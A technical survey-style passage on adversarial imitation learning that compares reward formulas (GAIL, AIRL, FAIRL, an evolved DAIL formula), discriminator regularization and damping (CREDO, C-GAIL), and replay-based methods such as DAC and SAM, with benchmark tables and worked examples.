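| GAIL | ln(1 + e^ℓ) | Jensen-Shannon | 1.61 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| AIRL | ℓ | Reverse KL | 1.39 | 0 | −1.39 |
| ln D | −ln(1 + e^(−ℓ)) | No standard name | −0.22 | −0.69 | −1.61 |
| FAIRL | −ℓ·e^ℓ | Forward KL | −5.55 | 0 | 0.35 |

Papers use the term "GAIL reward" for different formulas. Ghasemipour and colleagues use it for ln D, so their remark that GAIL's reward only discourages behavior applies to ln D, not to −ln(1 − D).

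Here p and q are again the expert's and the policy's densities. The reverse KL divergence is the average of ln(q/p) over the policy's data, which equals minus the average logit ℓ. AIRL's reward is ℓ, so maximizing it minimizes the reverse KL. The forward KL divergence is the average of ln(p/q) over the expert's data. To estimate it from the policy's data, FAIRL weights each pair by p/q, which equals e^ℓ. The forward KL is then the average of ℓ·e^ℓ over the policy's data, so maximizing FAIRL's reward, −ℓ·e^ℓ, minimizes it.

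GAIL's formula needs a different argument. A policy update holds the reward fixed, so the reward for a pair should depend on how fast the divergence grows as the policy visits that pair more often. An f-divergence is the average of f(q/p) over the expert's data, where f is convex and f(1) = 0. It grows at the rate f′(q/p), so the matching reward is −f′(q/p). In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2026) apply this rule to the Jensen-Shannon divergence and get −ln(1 − D) − ln 2. They don't name the divergence that gives the reward ln D. By the same rule, that divergence is, up to a constant factor and an added constant, the KL divergence from an even mixture of expert and policy data to the expert's data.

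Implementations drop the constant ln 2 from GAIL's reward, which makes the reward positive everywhere. This is harmless if every episode has the same length, but it changes the task if episode lengths vary.

Because f is convex, the matching reward −f′(q/p) rises with ℓ. Conversely, any smooth reward that rises with ℓ is the matching reward for some f-divergence. FAIRL's reward rises only up to ℓ = −1 and then falls, so it is not the matching reward for any f-divergence. Its average equals minus the forward KL, but the update doesn't account for how the reward itself changes with q. For the forward KL, the rule gives e^ℓ. Near a perfect match, e^ℓ is about 1 + ℓ while FAIRL's reward is about −ℓ, so FAIRL's updates there point away from the match.

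### What each formula favours

AIRL's reward is symmetric. It rewards a state-action pair that the policy underuses by a factor of four as much as it penalises one overused by the same factor. GAIL's reward is nearly flat for overused pairs. It falls only from 0.22 to 0.06 as the expert-to-policy ratio drops from 1/4 to 1/16, so it barely separates bad behaviour from worse. Over the same range ln D falls from −1.61 to −2.83, but ln D is nearly flat for underused pairs. Early in training, almost everything the policy does has a strongly negative logit, so AIRL's reward and ln D give a clearer direction than GAIL's reward.

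FAIRL's reward peaks at 0.37 for state-action pairs that the policy visits about 2.7 times as often as the expert, and it is negative for pairs that the policy visits less often than the expert. Ghasemipour and colleagues interpret this as covering the expert's distribution from the outside in.

The exponential makes these penalties very sensitive to errors in the logit. At a density ratio of 100, the reward is −461. If the discriminator overestimates that logit by 0.1, the reward becomes −520, a change far larger than the whole range of positive rewards. A few such pairs can dominate a batch, and a critic trained on squared errors will fit them at the expense of the other pairs.

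FAIRL has nevertheless worked well in some experiments. With four demonstrations, Ghasemipour and colleagues' FAIRL policies averaged 6,607 points on Ant, against 6,024 for AIRL, and 4,297 on Walker2d, against 3,979. The two methods scored about the same on HalfCheetah and Hopper. Both had similar tuning budgets, and Ghasemipour and colleagues note that either can beat the other with enough tuning. Chirra and colleagues gave all formulas the same settings, and FAIRL did poorly on both of their benchmarks. FAIRL may have done well elsewhere because a discriminator that easily distinguishes the policy's behaviour from the expert's keeps most logits below −1, where FAIRL's reward still rises as behaviour becomes more like the expert's.

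The choice of divergence should matter most when the policy cannot match the expert exactly. Suppose an expert driver passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, and the policy can represent only one cluster of actions. Minimizing the forward KL spreads that cluster over both sides, which may steer the car into the obstacle, while minimizing the reverse KL favours one side. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) gives this danger as a common reason to prefer the reverse KL. Ghasemipour and colleagues could neither confirm nor reject this preference, and they note that a proper test needs experts with several distinct behaviours.

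### The sign of the reward and the length of episodes

Most implementations give zero reward after an episode ends. If every reward is positive, a policy can then collect more by circling near the goal than by reaching it, and if every reward is negative, it can do better by ending the episode immediately, for example by falling over. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) counters this by adding an absorbing state, which the agent enters when an episode ends and never leaves. The discriminator is trained on this state in both expert and policy data and learns a reward for it, so ending an episode increases the total reward only when the expert would have ended it too.

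The effect disappears when the learner gets one reward for a complete output. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), for example, uses ln D to score whole responses from a language model.

### A reward formula found by evolutionary search

Chirra and colleagues searched for a reward formula by measuring how well policies trained with each candidate imitated the expert. They used SpaceInvaders from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, and started from the four formulas in the table. In each of ten generations, the search drew 20 pairs of formulas. The language model GPT-4.1-mini received the code and scores of each pair and wrote a new formula that combined them. PPO then trained policies with the new formula on 16 random seeds. Each formula's score was the Wasserstein distance between its policies' rollouts and the expert's, which can be computed without game points.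 The ten best formulas went on to the next generation. The whole search, with 200 candidates, took three hours.

The winner, which they call DAIL, is

r(ℓ) = 0.5 · sigmoid(ℓ) · (tanh(ℓ) + 1).

Here sigmoid(ℓ) is D, and 0.5 · (tanh(ℓ) + 1) equals sigmoid(2ℓ), so the reward is the product of two S-shaped curves, one twice as steep as the other. It lies between 0 and 1 and is 0.75 at a density ratio of 4, 0.25 at 1 and 0.01 at 1/4. On SpaceInvaders, it reduced the Wasserstein distance by 20% and raised the normalized return (0 for a random policy, 1 for the expert) by 12.5% compared with GAIL, the best of the original four.

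The formula also worked outside the game used for the search. On the other two MinAtar games it beat all four starting formulas, with returns of 0.66 on Asterix and 1.01 on Breakout, compared with 0.52 and 0.85 for GAIL. On five simulated robots in Brax, a fast physics simulator, its mean return was significantly higher than those of all four, though AIRL had a slightly higher median and beat it on Reacher. It also kept its lead over GAIL when A2C, another on-policy algorithm, replaced PPO, but that test used SpaceInvaders again, so it doesn't show transfer to new tasks.

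Chirra and colleagues attribute the gains to how the formula rewards poor behaviour. During training, most logits fell between −1 and 0, with a tail reaching about −2 that they associate with nearly random actions. At ℓ = −2, GAIL's reward is 18% of its value at ℓ = 0, while the evolved formula's reward is less than 1% of its value there.

Their ablation on SpaceInvaders supports this explanation. The full product did best, followed by sigmoid(2ℓ) alone and then sigmoid(ℓ) alone. At ℓ = −2, these rewards fall to about 1%, 4% and 24% of their values at ℓ = 0, so the rewards that drop more did better. All three stay between 0 and 1, so a bounded range cannot explain their differences. In a separate search on Breakout, the top formula was equivalent to sigmoid(3ℓ), and the DAIL formula multiplied by two came third. A steep drop in reward when ℓ is negative therefore seems to matter more than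 this exact product.

The advantage depends on the discriminator's regularizer. The next table gives average normalized returns over the three MinAtar games.

| Regularizer | Evolved formula | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Weight decay | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Spectral normalization | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.85 | 0.73 |

The evolved formula wins in three of the five cases. The main comparisons used a gradient penalty, and removing that penalty improves GAIL as much as switching to the evolved formula does. When each uses its best regularizer, the evolved formula scores 0.96 to GAIL's 0.85.

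GAIL's score of 0.32 with spectral normalization may come from a discriminator that is too flat. When all logits are close to zero, GAIL's reward is about 0.69 at every step, whatever the policy does, and small differences in imitation hardly change the total. The evolved formula's slope at zero, relative to its value there, is about twice GAIL's.

Chirra and colleagues list as a limitation that their formula corresponds to no valid f-divergence and so has no theoretical guarantee. By the rule above, this is too pessimistic. The formula rises with ℓ, and it equals −f′(u) for the convex function

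f(u) = −∫₁ᵘ dt / ((1 + t)(1 + t²)),

where u = q/p. With an ideal discriminator, it therefore has the same kind of justification as GAIL's reward.

The practical limits are more serious. The benchmarks are small. The search also chose the formula under the same fixed training settings as the MinAtar comparisons, which favours it over formulas that might need other settings. The formula is always positive, so it should favour long episodes, as GAIL does. The tests would not reveal this problem, because the Brax episodes all lasted 1,000 steps and the MinAtar games reward survival.

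Another of their results shows how much the reward's sign matters in those games. A reward from the squared Hellinger divergence, √(p/q) − 1, is negative wherever the policy visits a pair more often than the expert. It scored about zero on Asterix and Breakout but between 0.82 and 1.49 on the five robots. The evolved formula is a reasonable second candidate for tasks where survival is part of success, but tasks the expert finishes quickly would also need an absorbing state.

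### Clipping and bounding the reward

A simpler way to limit extreme rewards is to clip them at a threshold. The best-known proposal for GAIL is CREDO ("clipping reward of discriminator outlier"). Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Exploring Gradient Explosion in Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* after comparing three versions of GAIL that train deterministic policies with two that train stochastic ones. They ran each version 11 times on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. More than 36% of the deterministic runs failed. All the stochastic runs converged, though about ten times more slowly than the successful deterministic ones.

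Their explanation is that a deterministic policy almost never takes exactly the expert's action. They model the policy as a bell curve whose width shrinks to zero. The policy's density at the expert's action then goes to zero, the ideal D there approaches 1, and GAIL's reward grows without limit. They also state a theorem that the policy's gradient becomes infinite. The proof does not establish this for a mismatch of fixed size, because the gradient expression also contains the policy's density at the expert's action, which shrinks so fast that the product goes to zero.

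They also argue that AIRL's reward should reduce the problem because it reaches any given threshold at a higher D. It does, but at a threshold of 5, the value of D is 0.99331 with AIRL's reward and 0.99326 with the other, a difference too small to explain any improvement.

CREDO exists in two versions. The paper's main text describes a cap on the reward, which Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis repeat in their survey as min(−ln(1 − D), δ), where δ is the cap. The paper's pseudocode instead regularizes the discriminator by removing, before each discriminator update, every expert sample whose reward is at or above the threshold c. It leaves the policy's rewards unchanged. With c = 5, the discriminator stops training on expert samples once it gives them a probability of about 0.993.

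The second version fits the reported failures better. In the failed runs, Wang and colleagues observed rewards near zero from the start and a D close to 1 on expert data. Regularizers are meant to prevent this perfect separation, and a cap of 5 does not help a policy whose rewards are near zero.

CREDO sharply reduced the number of failed runs on all three tasks and needed about a tenth as much data as GAIL with PPO. But the listed settings include no gradient penalty, so the experiments do not show whether CREDO adds anything to a discriminator that already has one. The experiments also used an unusually large amount of expert data, one million points.

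GAIL's reward needs only an upper limit. AIRL's reward is unbounded in both directions, and the lower limit matters more because an overconfident discriminator mostly produces very negative logits on the policy's data. Work on language models clips the reward on both sides. For example, *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) clips each token's reward this way.

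Other methods choose a formula with a limited range from the outset. For a walking robot, *Unlocking the Potential of Soft Actor-Critic for Imitation Learning* (2025) uses the reward from adversarial motion priors, a form of AIL for movement:

r = max(0, 1 − 0.25(d − 1)²).

Here d is a raw score, not a probability, and its usual training targets are 1 for expert motion and −1 for the policy's. The reward is 1 at d = 1, 0.75 at d = 0 and 0 at d = −1. A fixed range is especially useful because the robot also receives a task reward for moving at the commanded speed. If the imitation reward could grow without limit, the weights set to balance the two rewards would stop balancing them during training.

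Clipping also removes information. If the discriminator's logits for a policy's actions run from −12 to −6 and the lower limit is −5, every action earns the same reward and the policy has nothing to learn from. Logging the share of rewards at each limit reveals this problem. A share near zero means clipping affects only outliers. If the share at the lower limit is large, weakening the discriminator or regularizing it more strongly is better than widening the range, which would bring back the extreme values.

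## Keeping the policy and the discriminator in balance

Regularization and the reward formula determine how useful the reward is for a fixed policy. But the policy and the discriminator both change during training, and they can keep changing in response to each other without converging.

### Why the updates oscillate

A game with two numbers has the same problem. One player adjusts x to minimize the product xy, and the other adjusts y to maximize it. In AIL, x is how far the policy overshoots the expert's action (negative if it falls short), and y is how heavily the discriminator penalizes overshooting. At the equilibrium, where x = y = 0, the policy matches the expert and the discriminator penalizes neither overshooting nor falling short.

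Gradient steps of size 0.1 change x by −0.1y and y by 0.1x. Suppose the game starts at x = 1 and y = 0. The overshoot makes y rise, and a positive y makes x fall. But y keeps rising while x is positive, so the penalty on overshooting is strongest when x reaches zero and the policy matches the expert. The penalty then pushes the policy into undershooting, y starts to fall, and the cycle repeats about every 63 steps.

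If both players move simultaneously, the new squared distance from the equilibrium is

(x − 0.1y)² + (y + 0.1x)² = 1.01(x² + y²),

so the distance grows by about 64% in 100 steps. GAIL alternates its updates instead, which means that y responds to the new x. Alternating stops the growth, but the distance then stays within about 5% of its starting value and the players circle forever.

Damping removes the cycle by subtracting 0.1y from each simultaneous update of y, which shrinks the distance to the equilibrium to roughly a hundredth of its starting value in 100 steps. Gradient ascent on xy − y²/2 gives the same update, so damping amounts to a penalty on extreme values of y.

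Averaging the players' positions over training is another way to get close to the equilibrium. After 1,000 alternating steps without damping, the players are still as far from the equilibrium as when they started, but the average of all their positions is within about 0.02 of it. This is why many convergence proofs apply to a mixture of all the policies from a training run and don't guarantee anything about the last one.

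### C-GAIL: damping the discriminator

C-GAIL, the method of Luo and colleagues, applies damping to GAIL. To derive it, they cut each episode to a single step, so that the discriminator's output for a state-action pair and the policy's probability for the same pair depend only on each other. With D as the probability that the pair came from the expert (the paper uses the opposite convention), the two values change during training as

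dD/dt = c·[π_E/D − π/(1 − D)]

dπ/dt = −c·[ln(1 − D) + λ ln π + λ]

where π and π_E are the policy's and the expert's probabilities of the action, c is the probability of the state, and λ is the weight of the policy's entropy bonus.

At the desired state, where D = ½ and π = π_E, the first expression is zero. The second equals c·[ln 2 − λ(1 + ln π_E)], which is generally not zero, so the policy drifts away. Part of this drift comes from the simplified one-step model, which lets the probabilities of all actions rise together. This is why the ln 2 remains even without an entropy bonus. If the probabilities must sum to one, as they should, only the entropy bonus causes drift, as in their analysis of full episodes.

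Luo and colleagues then add a controller, a correction that steers a system toward a chosen state. The discriminator's controller is −k(D − ½), which pulls D toward ½ with strength k. The policy's controller is the sum of a term that exactly cancels the drift at the desired state and an adjustable term that is zero there.

The controlled system is provably asymptotically stable, meaning that it converges to the desired state if it starts close enough. The proof linearizes the equations around that state and shows that small deviations die out. It does not establish how close the system must start, and it assumes one-step episodes, exact probabilities and continuous updates.

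The proof also contains a sign error in the determinant of the linearized system, where the 4c² term should be positive. With the correction, the system is stable for every k ≥ 0 when the adjustable term is zero. So in this model, the policy's controller is essential, and the cross-entropy loss already damps the discriminator enough. More damping can speed up or slow down convergence. With c = 1 and no entropy bonus, raising k from 0 to 1 increases the decay rate of deviations from 0.4 to 0.9 for an action the expert takes 10% of the time, but lowers it from 2 to 1 for an action the expert takes half the time.

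Unfortunately, the policy's controller contains π_E, the very thing the algorithm is trying to learn. The practical version of C-GAIL therefore drops it and adds only the discriminator's part to the discriminator's loss, as

(k/2) · mean[(D − ½)²]

over both expert and policy samples. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this version has no convergence guarantee, even in the one-step model.

When the policy nearly matches the expert, the penalty shrinks the ideal discriminator's deviation from ½ to 4/(4 + k) of its usual size, which is 80% at k = 1 and 29% at k = 10. In this range it acts almost exactly like the discriminator's entropy bonus with weight k/4, but the two differ at the extremes. For expert samples that the policy never produces, the ideal D under the penalty is still 1 when k is 2 or less, and falls to 0.65 at k = 10. A small k therefore does not replace a gradient penalty or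 another safeguard against memorization.

The main experiments added the penalty to Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), the off-policy method of Kostrikov and colleagues, and used four demonstrations and five random seeds. The table gives the final returns, their standard deviations, and the number of gradient updates needed to reach 95% of the maximum return.

| Task | Return, DAC | Return, with penalty | Updates, DAC | Updates, with penalty |
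|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,268 ± 1,301 | 4,239 ± 43 | 920,000 | 340,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,098 ± 63 | 5,102 ± 6 | 130,000 | 80,000 |
| Hopper | 3,521 ± 37 | 3,586 ± 9 | 510,000 | 60,000 |
| Reacher | −10.6 ± 5.6 | −8.6 ± 1.5 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Walker2d | 4,559 ± 303 | 5,913 ± 147 | 430,000 | 410,000 |

The clearest benefit is steadier returns. The range over which returns oscillated during training fell about tenfold on Ant and more than threefold on Walker2d. On Reacher, DAC's return kept spiking after it had reached the expert's level, and the penalty stopped the spikes. The policies also visited states more like the expert's. At the end of training, the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of states was less than half as large as without the penalty on all five tasks.

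Plain GAIL also improved. Its return on Ant rose from 2,087 to 2,411, compared with 2,408 for the expert, and values of k from 0.1 to 10 all helped. Results on Atari games were mixed. The penalty raised the score from −7 to 429 on Q*bert and from 13,943 to 23,913 on Hero, but lowered it slightly on Seaquest and left Pong far below the expert.

When Luo and colleagues added the penalty to DiffAIL, which uses a diffusion model as its discriminator, the return on Ant fell from 5,143 to 4,207. The expert's return was 4,228, so the policy trained with the penalty probably imitated the expert better. They did not compare the penalty with a discriminator entropy bonus, which should have a similar effect near the equilibrium. Still, the penalty takes one line of code and works across a wide range of weights, so it is a sensible first fix to try when returns oscillate.

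### Faster convergence from regularizing both sides

C-GAIL leaves the policy undamped. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, analysed a method that penalizes both sides. The policy maximizes the learned reward minus τ times its KL divergence from a reference policy. The reference can be a cloned policy. It can also be one that chooses all actions equally often, in which case the penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus. The reward learner maximizes the gap between the expert's total reward and the policy's, minus a quadratic penalty at each time step:

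(α/2) · (ω·mean_E[r²] + (1 − ω)·mean_π[r²])

Here r is the reward, which must lie between −1 and 1, α is the strength of the penalty, and ω sets how the penalty is split between expert data and policy data.

The quadratic penalty makes the reward change gradually as the policy changes. Without it, the best reward against a fixed policy is 1 wherever the expert visits a pair more often than the policy does and −1 wherever the expert visits it less often, so a tiny change in the policy can flip the reward from one extreme to the other. With the penalty set to α = 2 and ω = ½, the best reward is 2D* − 1, where D* is the ideal discriminator's output. This reward approaches zero as the policy gets closer to the expert.

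The algorithm repeats three steps for K episodes.

1. It estimates action values under the current reward from all transitions collected so far and adds a bonus for pairs that it has rarely tried. The new policy is the reference policy with each action's probability multiplied by e^(value/τ) and rescaled.
2. The policy runs for one episode.
3. The reward takes a gradient step, with a further penalty for moving away from the previous reward. This penalty grows with the amount of data, so the reward moves less as training goes on.

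After K episodes in the environment, the algorithm returns the average reward and a policy mixture that picks one of the K policies at random for each episode. Zhou and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this pair is within O(1/K + 1/N) of equilibrium, up to logarithmic factors, where N is the number of expert trajectories. The distance is the most the two sides together could gain by changing the policy or the reward.

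Earlier error bounds of similar generality shrink only as 1/√K and 1/√N. Reducing the error tenfold takes about a hundred times as much data at those rates, but only ten times as much at the new rate. The improvement comes from the curvature that the penalties add. Near the optimum, an estimation error of size δ changes the curved objective by only about δ². Since estimation errors typically shrink as 1/√N, their effect on the objective shrinks as 1/N.

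However, the bound applies to the regularized objective, not the return. A policy close to the regularized equilibrium can still perform worse than the expert because the KL penalty holds it near the reference. Weakening the penalties reduces this bias, but parts of the bound grow as 1/τ and 1/α. The faster rate also cannot carry over to the ordinary return in general. Foster and colleagues proved that, for general policy classes and stochastic experts, the number of demonstrations must grow as 1/ε² to bring the loss in return below ε.

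The theorem also does not cover deep networks as practitioners use them. It requires a convex class of rewards, in which the average of any two rewards is also in the class, and networks of a fixed size do not generally form one. Its exploration bonus would be hard to compute for a large network. The theorem is a good reason to regularize both the policy and the reward, but it does not specify how large the penalties should be.

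### OPT-AIL and AILBoost: learning against all past policies

Two earlier methods train the reward against past policies as well as the current one, so a single policy update can change the reward only a little. Both come with a theoretical argument and experiments.

*Provably and Practically Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with General Function Approximation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced OPT-AIL. Its reward update maximizes the gap between the expert's average total reward and that of all earlier policies, with a gradient penalty as the regularizer. After k episodes, the newest one makes up only 1/k of the policy data. The critic minimizes the usual bootstrapping error minus a small multiple of its value estimate for the initial state. This makes the estimates optimistic and encourages the policy to explore.

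For episodes of H steps, the theorem guarantees a loss in return of at most ε with about H²/ε² expert trajectories and H⁴/ε² episodes, multiplied by terms that measure the complexity of the reward and value classes. The guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from all iterations. Optimization error adds to the bound, and the theorem does not limit that error for neural networks.

Xu and colleagues tested OPT-AIL on eight simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, using 500,000 environment steps and five seeds. It matched or beat behavioural cloning and four other imitation methods on every task. With a single demonstration, it was the only method to reach or approach expert performance on Finger Spin, Walker Run and Hopper Hop. The comparison does not include DAC, which also trains its discriminator on all past data, so it does not show how much OPT-AIL's optimistic critic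 adds.

MB-AIL, a method described in the 2025 paper *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, separates the two learning problems further by learning a model of the environment's dynamics alongside the adversarial reward. The dynamics do not depend on the reward, so this model stays valid when the reward changes.

*Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares its method, AILBoost, with DAC. AILBoost borrows from boosting, which builds a strong predictor by adding weak ones in sequence. It keeps a weighted ensemble of policies, and each iteration proceeds as follows.

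1. The newest policy collects 1,000 samples.
2. The discriminator learns to separate the expert's data from the ensemble's, with each policy's samples counted according to its weight. Its ideal reward is the log density ratio between the expert and the whole ensemble.
3. SAC trains a new policy on this reward, starting from the previous policy.
4. The new policy enters the ensemble with a weight of 5%, and all older weights shrink by 5%.

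A policy's weight therefore halves about every 14 iterations. During evaluation, the program draws one policy from the ensemble for each episode. Storing many policies takes memory, but the oldest ones have so little weight that the program could delete them.

On five DeepMind Control Suite tasks with three seeds, AILBoost consistently matched the expert using one demonstration. Its average score was higher than DAC's, but it had only about a 50% chance of beating DAC on a randomly chosen task, so its advantage came from large gains on some tasks. The gap was widest on the hardest task, Humanoid Stand. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the weights. Chang and colleagues tried five values each for the ensemble weight and the numbers of discriminator and policy updates. DAC shared most of AILBoost's other settings but used a different update schedule.

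### Practical controls

**Update ratio.** The simplest way to adjust the balance is to change how many updates each network gets. According to *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, one discriminator update per policy update leaves the discriminator under-trained, and the policy can then exploit its noisy reward. The paper's method takes several discriminator steps per policy update.

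The damped version of the xy game shows why this can work. For a given x, the best y is x. If y reaches that value before every policy step, x shrinks by 10% each time and never oscillates. Similarly, Chirra and colleagues note that AIL converges to the expert's occupancy measure if the discriminator reaches its optimum at every iteration. With few demonstrations, however, extra discriminator steps are safe only if the discriminator is regularized to keep it from memorizing them.

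Chang and colleagues varied the ratio of policy updates to discriminator updates in AILBoost, using five demonstrations. Their standard schedule had 1,000 policy updates for every 100 discriminator updates. Cutting the discriminator updates to 10 or 1 generally hurt performance. With more policy updates per discriminator update, the policy also needed many more environment steps, although it could still eventually reach the expert's level. Extra updates to either network required more environment steps as well as more compute.

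**Separate learning rates.** A lower learning rate for the discriminator makes the reward change more slowly without changing the number of updates, which gives the critic time to adapt. If the rate is too low, the discriminator keeps penalizing mistakes that the policy no longer makes. Unequal rates also do not remove the underlying cycle. In the undamped xy game with simultaneous steps, a smaller step for y slows the outward spiral but never turns it inward. Luo and colleagues halved the learning rate every 100,000 gradient steps, which makes late oscillations smaller but also slows any remaining learning.

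**Discriminator warm-up.** An untrained discriminator gives almost random rewards, and training on them can ruin a good initial policy. Warm-up avoids this by first training the discriminator with the policy frozen. *FAIL* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used warm-up when fine-tuning an image generator on 13,000 expert images. It initialized the policy by behavioural cloning and froze it for the first 25 of 400 training steps.

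Too long a warm-up can make the discriminator overconfident. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe how such a discriminator can score poor transitions near 1 early in training, causing spikes in the reward. Starting from a cloned policy reduces this risk because its data overlap more with the expert's. Warm-up protects only the start of training. The version of FAIL that treats the discriminator's output as a plain reward improved quickly but collapsed after about 450 steps. Another version, which sends the discriminator's gradient directly into the generator, was still improving at step 2,000.

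Some programs freeze the discriminator, skipping its updates, whenever its accuracy exceeds a threshold. This saves compute and stops the discriminator from getting far ahead of the policy. Freezes happen mostly early in training, when almost any classifier can tell the policy from the expert. During a freeze, the policy trains on a fixed, imperfect reward and can learn to exploit its errors. Freezing also holds accuracy down, which makes accuracy useless as a warning sign. This may have happened in the Klask experiment of Sohm and colleagues. C-GAIL's penalty is gentler because it weakens confident outputs without stopping the discriminator from learning.

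**Slow-moving reward copies.** A program can keep a second copy of the discriminator, move its weights a small fraction of the way toward the current ones after each update, and compute rewards from the copy. The reward then changes gradually, and one bad discriminator update has little effect on it. OPT-AIL uses this kind of slow copy to compute its critic's training targets, but not its reward.

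Training the policy against a slow copy of the discriminator adds delay, which can make oscillation worse. Suppose that x in the undamped xy game responds to a copy of y that closes 10% of its gap to the current y at each step. With simultaneous updates, the distance from equilibrium grows to almost 14 times its starting value in 100 steps, compared with 1.64 times without the copy. Adding the damping term makes the game converge, but much more slowly than damping without the copy. A slow copy is useful against noisy rewards, but it needs a damped discriminator and should not be used to stop cycling.

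## Reusing past experience to save environment steps

Damping and careful scheduling make training steadier, but it can still need more environment steps than a physical robot can supply. The usual remedy is to train on old data as well as new, which saves steps but changes what the discriminator's logit measures.

### Two separate costs

GAIL needs few demonstrations but many environment steps. *Enabling Off-Policy Imitation Learning with Deep Actor-Critic Stabilization* (Sen and Bhatnagar, 2025) treats these as two separate kinds of sample efficiency. Kostrikov and colleagues report that GAIL can learn most MuJoCo tasks from about 200 expert transitions (single steps from one state to the next) but may need up to 25 million environment steps. In one of their comparisons, replacing TRPO with PPO reduced the number of environment steps from 25 million to about 10 million. A robot that takes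 20 actions per second would need about two weeks of non-stop operation to complete 25 million steps.

The two figures are related because GAIL substitutes practice for further demonstrations. The demonstrations only have to define the target, and the policy learns by trial and error how to reach the expert's states and return to them after a mistake.

On-policy learning gets little out of each environment step. TRPO uses a batch for one update and then discards it. It also estimates the value of an action by adding up the rewards that followed it, and these sums vary so much between episodes that every update needs a large batch. Blondé and Kalousis (2018), in *Sample-Efficient Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial Nets*, point out that taking more updates on the same batch often changes the policy destructively. The discriminator increases the number of environment steps needed,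 because each of its updates requires new negatives, the samples labelled as not coming from the expert.

### Discriminator-Actor-Critic

DAC, the method of Kostrikov and colleagues, reuses old data for both the policy and the discriminator. It repeats three steps.

1. The policy acts for one episode, and the program adds the transitions to a replay buffer.
2. The discriminator takes as many gradient steps as the episode had time steps. Each uses a batch of expert transitions and an equally large batch from the buffer, with a gradient penalty added to the cross-entropy loss.
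3. TD3 updates the policy and critics the same number of times, again with batches from the buffer. The program computes the rewards for each batch with the latest discriminator.

TD3 can use old transitions because its critics learn from single steps and do not need complete episodes from the current policy. With batches of 100, TD3 would use each transition about 100 times on average, while TRPO uses it once.

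The DAC paper's equations define D as the probability that a pair came from the policy, but its pseudocode uses ln D − ln(1 − D) as the reward, which is correct only if D is the probability that the pair came from the expert.

Old data are less suitable for the discriminator, because GAIL's objective compares the expert with the current policy. Importance weights would correct the mismatch by multiplying each buffer sample's loss by q/b, where q and b are the densities of its state-action pair under the current policy and in the buffer. If a pair is four times as frequent under the current policy as in the buffer, each stored copy counts four times. Kostrikov and colleagues left the weights out because the densities are hard to estimate and the weighted updates can have high variance, and they found that the algorithm worked well without the weights.

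With four demonstrations and ten random seeds, DAC outperformed GAIL on every MuJoCo task within the first million steps. Kostrikov and colleagues reported that DAC reduced the number of environment steps needed by an average factor of ten. DAC also learned two robot-arm tasks from noisy human demonstrations recorded with a virtual reality headset.

DAC added replay but also changed the learning algorithm, the discriminator's regularizer and the treatment of episode endings, so the factor of ten does not measure the effect of replay alone. Some of the return on these tasks does not require imitation. On Hopper, a policy trained without demonstrations, using GAIL's reward formula with the discriminator's output fixed at 0.5, reached about a third of the expert's return.

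### SAM: fresh and old negatives together

Blondé and Kalousis developed a similar method, SAM (Sample-efficient Adversarial Mimic), at about the same time. Its learner is DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), TD3's predecessor, which has one critic instead of two. The main difference from DAC is that SAM updates the discriminator first with transitions that the policy has just collected, and then with transitions from the buffer. Each update uses an equal number of expert samples.

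On five MuJoCo tasks with four seeds, SAM needed between a tenth and a hundredth of GAIL's environment steps to reach expert performance. This comparison is better controlled than DAC's in one respect, because both methods used the same discriminator code. However, SAM generally took longer in real time because it replaces environment steps with extra computation, which is worthwhile on a robot but may not be in a fast simulator.

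SAM uses GAIL's positive reward without an absorbing state, so DAC is the safer choice when the expert finishes a task quickly.

SAM's policy is deterministic, so it could also follow the discriminator's gradient directly, as a GAN's generator does. Blondé and Kalousis tried adding this gradient to the critic's and found that it made the results worse. The discriminator's gradient improves only the immediate reward, whereas the critic's also accounts for an action's effects on later steps.

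### What buffer negatives do to the logit

Let p be the expert's density at a state-action pair. When the negatives come from the current policy, the ideal logit is ln(p/q). When they come from a buffer, the same derivation gives

ln(p/b).

The buffer's density b is an average over all the policies that contributed to it. *Noise-Guided Transport for Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that a larger buffer also contains data from older policies.

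Suppose the expert and the current policy both have a density of 0.2 at some pair, while the buffer's density there is 0.05 because earlier policies rarely visited it. The policy already matches the expert at this pair, so the logit should be 0, but with negatives drawn from the buffer it is ln 4, or about 1.39. The table compares this case with three others.

| Situation | Expert | Current policy | Buffer | Logit with current negatives | Logit with buffer negatives |
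|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy has just learned the behaviour | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0 | 1.39 |
| The policy now overuses the behaviour | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.05 | −1.10 | 0.69 |
| The policy has lost the behaviour | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1.39 | 0 |
| The policy has corrected an old excess | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0 | −3.00 |

In the first row, the lag is mostly helpful. The policy keeps getting a high reward for behaviour it has just learned, which makes it less likely to lose that behaviour in the next few updates. Old negatives also keep past mistakes in the discriminator's training data. A discriminator trained only on fresh samples can forget a mistake soon after the policy stops making it, and the policy may then make it again.

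The second and third rows are worse because the reward points in the wrong direction or disappears. If the reward is the logit, the policy is rewarded for a behaviour it already uses three times too often and gets no extra reward for recovering one it has lost. In the last row, the penalty continues after the policy has corrected the excess, so the policy may start to avoid something the expert occasionally does.

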